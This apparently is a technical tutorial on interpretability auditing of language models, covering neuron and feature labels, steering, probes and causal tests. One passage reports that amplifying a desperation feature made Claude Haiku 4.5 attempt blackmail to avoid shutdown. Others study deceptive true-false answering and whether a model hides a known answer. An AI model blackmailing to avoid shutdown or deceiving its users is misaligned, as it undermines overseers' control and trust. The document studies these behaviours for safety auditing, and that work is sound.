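There are two common ways to label a unit by its output. One is to project its output vector onto the vocabulary, as in direct logit attribution, and list the tokens whose logits it would raise or lower most. This takes a single matrix multiplication. The other is to amplify the unit while the model runs on some prompts, and list the tokens whose logits change most. Amplification is an intervention, so its results include the effects of later layers, which the projection leaves out.

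Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with activation-based ones for about 12,000 neurons and SAE features in four models. For the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of text, one while amplifying the unit and two while amplifying randomly chosen other units. A second language model then tried to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

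Activation-based labels did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all three sources generally did best on both. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the label based only on output evidence came within 3.5 points of the activation-based label on the *input* test, so the output-based method, which takes less compute, is sometimes a reasonable substitute. The output test was much harder for MLP units, where even good scores were only 45% to 50%.

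Activation labels and output labels can describe different parts of what a feature does. One feature was active mainly on passages about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. This suggests that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also read both labels for each of 100 Gemma-2 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the activation label, and for another 23 the two labels complemented each other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

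Output labels also have weaknesses. They consist of vocabulary tokens, so they give a poor description, if any, of a feature that tracks position in a text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it. Such a label for L10H7, the head in GPT-2 small that makes the words it attends to less likely, could name the right words but omit that the head suppresses them.

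### Features that detect and features that steer

Steering means amplifying or weakening a feature to change what a model writes. Researchers often choose the feature by a label based on what activates it, assuming that a feature that responds to a concept will also make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested this assumption on 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

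They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

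$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad \text{output score} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Its input score of 0 means that the tokens that activate it differ from the ones it promotes, though it may still activate on a consistent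 set of tokens.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of concept-related tokens per steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This comparison is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A fairer test is AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model rates how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. The scores below are for the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model.

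| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues measured them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares the third row with the first. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered result, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. Choosing features by their output clearly helps, but prompting still scored about twice as high.

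### A neuron that writes "John"

Neurons are often considered harder to interpret than learned features because many respond to unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project for Anthropic's Fellows programme, instead examines what neurons contribute to the output.

The paper's clearest example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both of these otherwise seemingly unrelated prompts, it pushes the model's output toward "John". Its automated label, which describes when it activates, doesn't mention John.

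To read a neuron's output vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced that July. Unlike a plain projection onto the vocabulary, the J-lens approximately accounts for later layers:

1. Measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer. The table of these responses is a matrix, the Jacobian.
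2. Average the matrix over many token positions to get $J_\ell$.
3. Multiply the neuron's output vector $w$ by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The highest scores in $W_U J_\ell w$ belong to the tokens that the vector would typically promote.

The sign of a neuron's activation also matters. In Llama's MLPs, the activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be negative. The John neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of $w$. An auditor who projected $w$ without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

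The lens describes an average effect, which may not hold in a particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that very noisy measurements at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Some consistency is unavoidable because a neuron can write only multiples of one vector, but that vector could have mixed unrelated concepts. The result suggests that it rarely does. Many neurons that seem polysemantic from their inputs may therefore have a simpler role on the output side. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the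 model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Describing neurons by their part in a circuit

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, traced both the earlier neurons that drove each neuron it examined in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the later ones that used its output. It then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

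The strongest neuron activations had the most effect on the model's loss. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in each run increased the loss by only 2.9%. This is useful for auditors, because descriptions are also most accurate for strong activations.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. Both results test whether the descriptions capture what activates a neuron. In a third test, the researchers replaced the neuron's real activation at each token with a model's prediction, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. But the neuron's own output vector still determined what it contributed downstream, as a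 head's own output weights did when Hayes and colleagues replaced attention patterns with programs. The 73% is therefore good evidence that the descriptions predict *when* a neuron matters, but weaker evidence that they explain what it contributes.

Auditors can also find relevant neurons by their effects, without labels. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B affected the choice between singular and plural verbs. When they kept about 200 neurons and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. Replacing those 200 instead removed almost all of the preference. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP's output instead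 of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those coordinates needed about 100 times as many units.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, the idea that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. His main case is the image model InceptionV1, whose final layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary architectural changes, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right about neurons, the connections between units can still be misleading.

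### Reading a role from weights alone

An auditor who distrusts activation-based labels might examine the weights instead, since they are the same for every text. Multiplying the vector that one unit writes by the direction that another reads gives a "virtual weight", the strength of the direct connection between them. But thousands of units share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so some pairs have strong connections that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these connections in artificial networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found them in a transformer trained on real text in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

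The transformer had one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One of its tokens was "IN", which appears in "ACETYLCHOLINE" just before the final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token promoted "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection could only make predictions worse. Someone reading only the weights would have reported that promoting "utions" was the main role of "IN".

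Turner and colleagues used two measures to identify such connections. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $c$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

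In an invented example, a token has a weight of 4 to an output with probability 0.00001 and a weight of 1 to an output with probability 0.2. Where the token is present, the first weight has an effectiveness of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 16 \times 0.00001 = 0.00008$ and the second has $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The smaller weight is 1,000 times as effective because the larger one promotes an output that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely. The real weight from "IN" to "utions" was also only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place.

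Input weights can also be misleading about what activates a unit. One feature in the same model was active on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive input weights came from positions in the text. A second input, arriving through attention, almost exactly cancelled the effect of position. The feature relied on attention to code-related tokens, and negative weights from other kinds of white space kept it inactive on those.

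Large weights can be informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights helped the model. Effectiveness is also an imperfect guide, because although the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, but roughly 100 million weights remained. The measurements also take too much computation to apply in full to a large model.

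The vocabulary projection used for output labels is a list of weights of this kind, so an auditor should check the top tokens by changing the unit on texts where it is normally active, especially if some of the tokens make little sense in those texts.

### Matching the label to its use

For detection, such as flagging harmful requests, the activation-based label matters because a detector uses only the unit's activation, not what the unit writes. An auditor should test that label on text from several sources. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using evidence about both what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

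Steering depends on what a unit outputs. The same neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour.

Explaining a computation is harder than labelling its features, because two features can share both an input label and an output label and still do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that were active on "green" and whose top output tokens were nearly all versions of "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest downstream connections, weighted by how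 often the features were active together, led to features for colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each of ten similar-looking groups by how likely they were to change the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 with activating examples alone, 0.446 with top output tokens added, and 0.355 with downstream connections as well. Ten groups is a small sample, and the best score is far from perfect, so downstream connections are better for choosing which features to test than for replacing the test.

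The difference can matter in a safety audit. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and amplified them in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature made the model attempt blackmail. The downstream connections suggested that this feature leads the model to act on desperation and that the others lead it only to discuss desperation.

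## Deciding what can be claimed about how a model uses information

Many audits start with a question about information instead of a component. A regulator may ask whether a loan model uses an applicant's postcode, or a developer may ask whether a model that answered wrongly had the right answer available. "Uses" could refer to any of five claims:

1. The information is present, so someone could read the postcode from the model's activations.
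2. Some head attends to the postcode.
3. Some component writes information about the postcode onward, where later components can read it.
4. The behaviour needs the information, so removing it changes the decision.
5. The model uses the information as the particular content named, for example as a sign of how wealthy a neighbourhood is.

Attention patterns provide evidence about claim 2, direct logit attribution about claim 3, and ablation about claim 4. Researchers usually support claim 1 with a probe, but then often write as if they had shown claim 4 or 5.

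### What a probe can and can't show

A probe that predicts a property from activations may have found the property there, or it may have learned to do the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these possibilities using ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label.

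A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could learn almost any labelling, so its high score on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy.

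*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Selectivity is therefore better for choosing between probes than for measuring how much grammar a model has encoded. Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats a high score as a sign that the model encodes the property.

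A model may encode a property that plays no part in its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on tasks that did or didn't require properties such as a verb's tense. Probes detected these properties about equally well in both cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore asks researchers to specify whether they claim that a representation forms or that the model uses it.

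### Removing what the probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses information by deleting what a classifier could read from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until the classifiers did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. For comparison, they repeated the test with the same number of random directions removed instead.

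| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

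BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any information was removed. A probe could easily read where phrases started, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT's last step uses that information. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much.

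Elazar and colleagues showed that BERT's last step makes little or no use of what a linear probe can read about phrase starts. BERT could see the words it was predicting in the phrase experiment. When the researchers hid them, as in BERT's training, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as they suggest, so the result doesn't show that BERT has no use for phrases.

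Probes for truthfulness have the same problem, and a mistake here could affect a safety audit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each one's direction matched that of an existing truth probe, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

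On statements not used to rank the features, removing the features that appeared on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 8.5%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The paper's headline figures of 27% and 6% come from statements that were also used in the ranking, so the gap between 12.2% and 8.5% is the better estimate.

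The removals also show that the shared features push the model towards saying "True", which someone could easily mislabel as honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate.

### Readable but wrong

A probe can sometimes find the right answer inside a model that has just given the wrong one. In one condition in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model had to pick one of about 50 candidate values. When it picked the wrong one, a probe could still read the right value from the final layer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper describes the value as "present but not used".

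A model may use information without giving it enough weight to determine the answer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tests this in models that answer questions about recorded speech. Probes could decode the emotion in the speaker's voice from a late layer, but the models' answers reflected only part of that information. The researchers shifted the activation along the average difference between activations for two emotions, such as happy and sad. In another test, they replaced it with the activation from a different recording. Both changes affected the answers, so later layers do respond to this signal, and "underweighted" would describe the results better than "ignored".

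### Three criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science ask when an internal state represents something and doesn't merely vary with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts their answers into three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property during a task:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
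- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about a particular input.

In one of Harding's examples, BERT has been trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher would check for information by training a probe to identify parts of speech from BERT's activations. They would check for use by making the part of speech harder to read from the activations, without changing anything else, and seeing whether BERT's classifications got worse. They would check for misrepresentation by seeing whether the probe outputs "verb" at "waltzes" and whether correcting the activation to "noun" fixes the mistake.

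The test for use is hard to carry out properly. Nobody knows how BERT's later layers read the part of speech, so Harding requires the intervention to make *every* plausible probe less certain. She leaves open which probes are plausible. The intervention could also damage other properties that the same activations carry. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

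*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general, and rejects the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds that criterion redundant when the question is what a model believes, though it keeps criteria similar to the other two. Auditors can accept less general claims, because they have to name the task anyway. They should probably still test for misrepresentation, whether or not the theory needs the criterion, because the test predicts a particular mistake and a particular repair, which few other tests of a named content do.

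Someone could also predict all of BERT's judgements correctly from a wrong account of how BERT makes them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. A claim about *how* a model reaches an answer needs evidence about the model's intermediate steps.

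### Four tests of the same head

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head if removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read the task from its output, and putting its output back repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) calls these tests necessity, decodability and ablation reversal, and adds a fourth, cross-prompt transfer. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

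Quirke studied versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 prompts of each type and a set of factual questions as a control. For each model and prompt type, Quirke zeroed heads one at a time to find those that hurt performance on that type more than on any other, then combined the best five. In 13 of the 18 pairings of model and prompt type, the combined set had a clearly selective effect.

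In Qwen, removing the five heads chosen for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cut its probability to about 15% of the original. The largest effect on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. The leading head, L0H0, also looked promising on its own. Quirke removed it, then restored its original activation only at the prompt positions, which repaired 82% of the damage from removing L0H0. Restoring the activation only at the answer positions repaired 6%. L0H0 therefore matters while the model processes the question, as we would expect of a head that carries the requested operation.

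Quirke then moved L0H0's activation from a prompt about adding hours to a matching prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. This doesn't show that the activation transferred "add", because the corresponding rise was 1.338 when the source and target prompts used the same operation. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including some that were wrong but had the right format. L0H0's activation carried something about the source prompt in general.

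The head's position makes this less surprising. L0H0 is in the first layer, so it reads only the tokens. It could pass on the word "after" or "before", but not the result of any earlier processing.

None of the eight heads and sets of heads that Quirke lists as working mainly on the prompt passed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect on the target prompt, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and for others the controls moved it just as much. Decodability was a particularly easy test to pass. Probes could identify the kind of prompt from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but they did at least as well with random heads from the same layers.

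Whether a component appears necessary can also depend on the metric. The leading head for arithmetic in Qwen, L23H12, passed the selectivity screen based on log-probabilities. But when Quirke had the model write its answers, removing the head spoiled 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of the answers of another kind, so the damage was no longer specific to arithmetic.

### What the failed transfers leave open

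Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, though these covered every model and every kind of computation. The main results lack complete confidence intervals. The experiments also concentrated on selected attention heads, so MLPs or larger groups of heads could perform the operation instead.

A failed transfer is informative only if the test would have detected a successful one. Quirke checked this in two settings. In Qwen, adding a known function vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is how the heads had been tested.

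For the other check, Quirke trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, three times from different starting points. In one model, a compact state in the residual stream controlled the operation, and intervening on that state overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two models had no strong state of this kind, so they provide no evidence for or against the method. Neither check shows that the test can detect an operation carried by attention heads in a full-sized model when the prompt specifies a different one.

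Another reason the failures don't prove that the heads lack the operation is that when a single head encodes "add" and the rest of the prompt's activations still encode "subtract", those activations may override the head's effect. The same-operation control shows that L0H0's apparent success wasn't specific, but even a head with no effect might carry part of the operation.

Quirke also looked for a state that selects the inner operation in problems such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. A probe easily distinguished addition from subtraction in Qwen's residual stream. Adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, so the 95% upper limit for the true rate is 10.9%. A large effect is therefore unlikely for that direction at that layer. A repeat of the test in Llama failed before the intervention, so it provides no evidence.

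### Representing a concept and producing the answer

An attention head that identifies a concept consistently may not be one that makes the model act on it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for both kinds of head in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, and tested each with open-ended questions in English and in another language, and with multiple-choice questions in English.

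One study found function-vector heads by patching, as in earlier work. To find heads that represent a relation regardless of format, it compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar when two prompts shared a relation and different when they didn't. The study calls the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

The top five heads picked by the two methods did not overlap in any model, and the top 20 had between zero and four heads in common. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, so the vectors encoded the prompt format as well as the relation.

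The difference is clear in an example with Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt mixed pairs of opposites with French translations and ended with "salty", which the model tended to translate. The researchers added a vector for "opposite" taken from each format:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector's largest effect | Concept vector's largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
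| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

Concept vectors were more consistent, but their effects were usually smaller across all the tests. They did very little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that concept heads may detect a task that function-vector heads then carry out, or that concept heads may belong to a separate backup mechanism.

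For an auditor, "this head represents opposites" and "this head makes the model give opposites" are therefore separate findings, even given the steering results. Those results show that later layers *can* respond to a concept vector, but patching gave little evidence that the heads it comes from normally drive the answer. The search also favoured heads that distinguish all seven relations, so it could have missed a head that represents only opposites.

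### A wrong answer after a harmful request

Claude 3.5 Haiku often answers a multiple-choice question incorrectly if the user first says they plan to use the answer to do harm. In November 2025, Goel and colleagues investigated whether the model still represents the right answer when this happens.

The test had 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly without the harmful statement and 48.1% correctly with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model wasn't reliably choosing the wrong option, which it would have done if it had identified the right answer and always avoided it.

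Haiku has a "correct answer" feature that normally makes certain attention heads attend to the right option. After a harmful statement, this feature was weaker overall, but it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. This supports claim 1, that information about the right answer is present, provided the feature means the same thing in harmful contexts as in ordinary ones.

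The researchers next asked whether the heads still picked the right option and something later reversed the choice. The heads often attended to the wrong option, so the problem arose before any later reversal. QK attribution pointed to a feature that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. On the query side, this feature interacted with features for harmful content at the options and lowered attention to those options. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

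Weakening that one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. This narrower test is the better evidence that the right answer was already available. It changes where those heads attend but not what they read at each option, which left little opportunity for the model to compute the answer afresh.

The explanation is incomplete. If harmful content at the right option keeps the heads from attending to it, weakening the harm feature there should raise accuracy. It didn't do so consistently, although strengthening the feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that the model assesses harm using more features and layers than they changed, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

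The experiments support the claim that Haiku usually still represents the right answer after a harmful statement, and that a refusal feature interferes with the heads that would normally retrieve it. Saying that Haiku "knows the answer and hides it" would go further, because hiding implies a purpose, which the experiments don't show. The interference could have spread from ordinary refusals without anything in the model aiming to deceive.

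### An invented audit of non-use

Suppose a lender says that its language model doesn't use postcodes when recommending whether to approve a loan. As evidence, the lender offers an attention plot in which the postcode receives 2% of the attention from the final position, averaged over all heads.

An auditor swaps the postcode for another with the same number of tokens and leaves the rest of the application unchanged. The log-odds of approval change by 0.9, enough to take an applicant's chance from 50% to 71%. The lender replies that the plot must have missed a few important heads, so the auditor blocks attention from the final position to the postcode in every head and layer, then repeats the swap. The log-odds still change by 0.8.

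The final position doesn't need to look at the postcode, because other tokens have already done so. In earlier layers, the tokens after the postcode attended to it and stored information about it, much as "a" came to hold information about Zambia in the *HeadVis* example. To find the route, the auditor blocks attention to the postcode from different positions:

| Positions that can't attend to the postcode | Change in log-odds when the postcode is swapped |
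|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| The final position | 0.8 |
| The town name and the line break after it | 0.3 |
| All later positions | 0 |

Most of the effect passes through the town name and the line break. The last row is only a check on the auditor's code, because blocking every route out of the postcode has to remove the effect.

The swap is good evidence that the postcode affects the decision, but before saying why, the auditor should check whether the model is reacting to a mismatch between the new postcode and the town. Choosing replacement postcodes from the same town would avoid that mismatch. The auditor could also swap something that shouldn't matter, such as the application's reference number. If that moves the log-odds by only 0.05, random sensitivity to the text can't explain the 0.9 change from swapping the postcode.

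To claim that the model uses the postcode as a sign of neighbourhood wealth, the auditor would need many pairs of postcodes that differ in wealth but are alike in other ways, such as region and the ethnic mix of residents. Within those pairs, the change in log-odds should follow the difference in wealth. Without this evidence, the auditor can claim only that the postcode affects the decision.

Even if the swap had changed nothing, the lender would still have to limit its claim. An average effect of zero could result from a rise of 0.9 for half the applicants and an equal fall for the rest, so the auditor should report individual changes as well as the mean. The model might also get the neighbourhood from the town or an employer's address. The auditor could defend the finding that swapping the postcode changed the log-odds by less than 0.1 in each of 400 applications, but would also have to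 test those other fields to support the claim that the model doesn't use where applicants live.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A selective probe reads a property from a layer | "The property is readable from this layer on these texts" | "The model uses the property" |
| A head puts high attention on a token | "The head attends to this token on these prompts" | "The head retrieves the word" |
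| A token receives little attention | "This head attends little to the token" | "The model ignores the token" |
| Direct logit attribution is positive | "The head's output directly raises this answer's score" | "The model needs this head to answer" |
| Removing a head does more damage than removing random heads | "This behaviour depends partly on the head" | "The head performs the computation" |
| Restoring the head's activation repairs the damage | "The head's contribution matters at these positions" | "The head stores the requested operation" |
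| Moving the activation to another prompt changes the answer as predicted, and by more than matched controls | "The activation carries information that selects this operation in these prompts" | "This is the only place where the model represents the operation" |
| Swapping an input changes the answer | "The input affects the answer" | "The model uses the input for the reason we suspected" |
| Swapping an input has no detectable effect | "Any effect was smaller than this limit in these cases" | "The model never uses this information" |

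An auditor can combine rows. If a head attends to a name and writes the same name, and removing the head lowers the right answer's score, the auditor could fairly say that the head helps copy the name. That claim still covers only the prompts on which the auditor ran all three tests.

Whatever the wording, a reader needs five things to check it:

- The prompts: how many there were, where they came from, and whether the auditor used the same ones to choose the component and to test it.
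- The metric: what the auditor measured, the size of the effect in its original units, and the uncertainty.
- The controls: what happened with random components, matched prompts or irrelevant swaps.
- The scope: the model version, layers, positions and tasks that the finding covers, including any planned tests that failed to run.
- The untested alternatives: other routes, backup components or correlated properties that could explain the result, and the experiment that would rule each one out.
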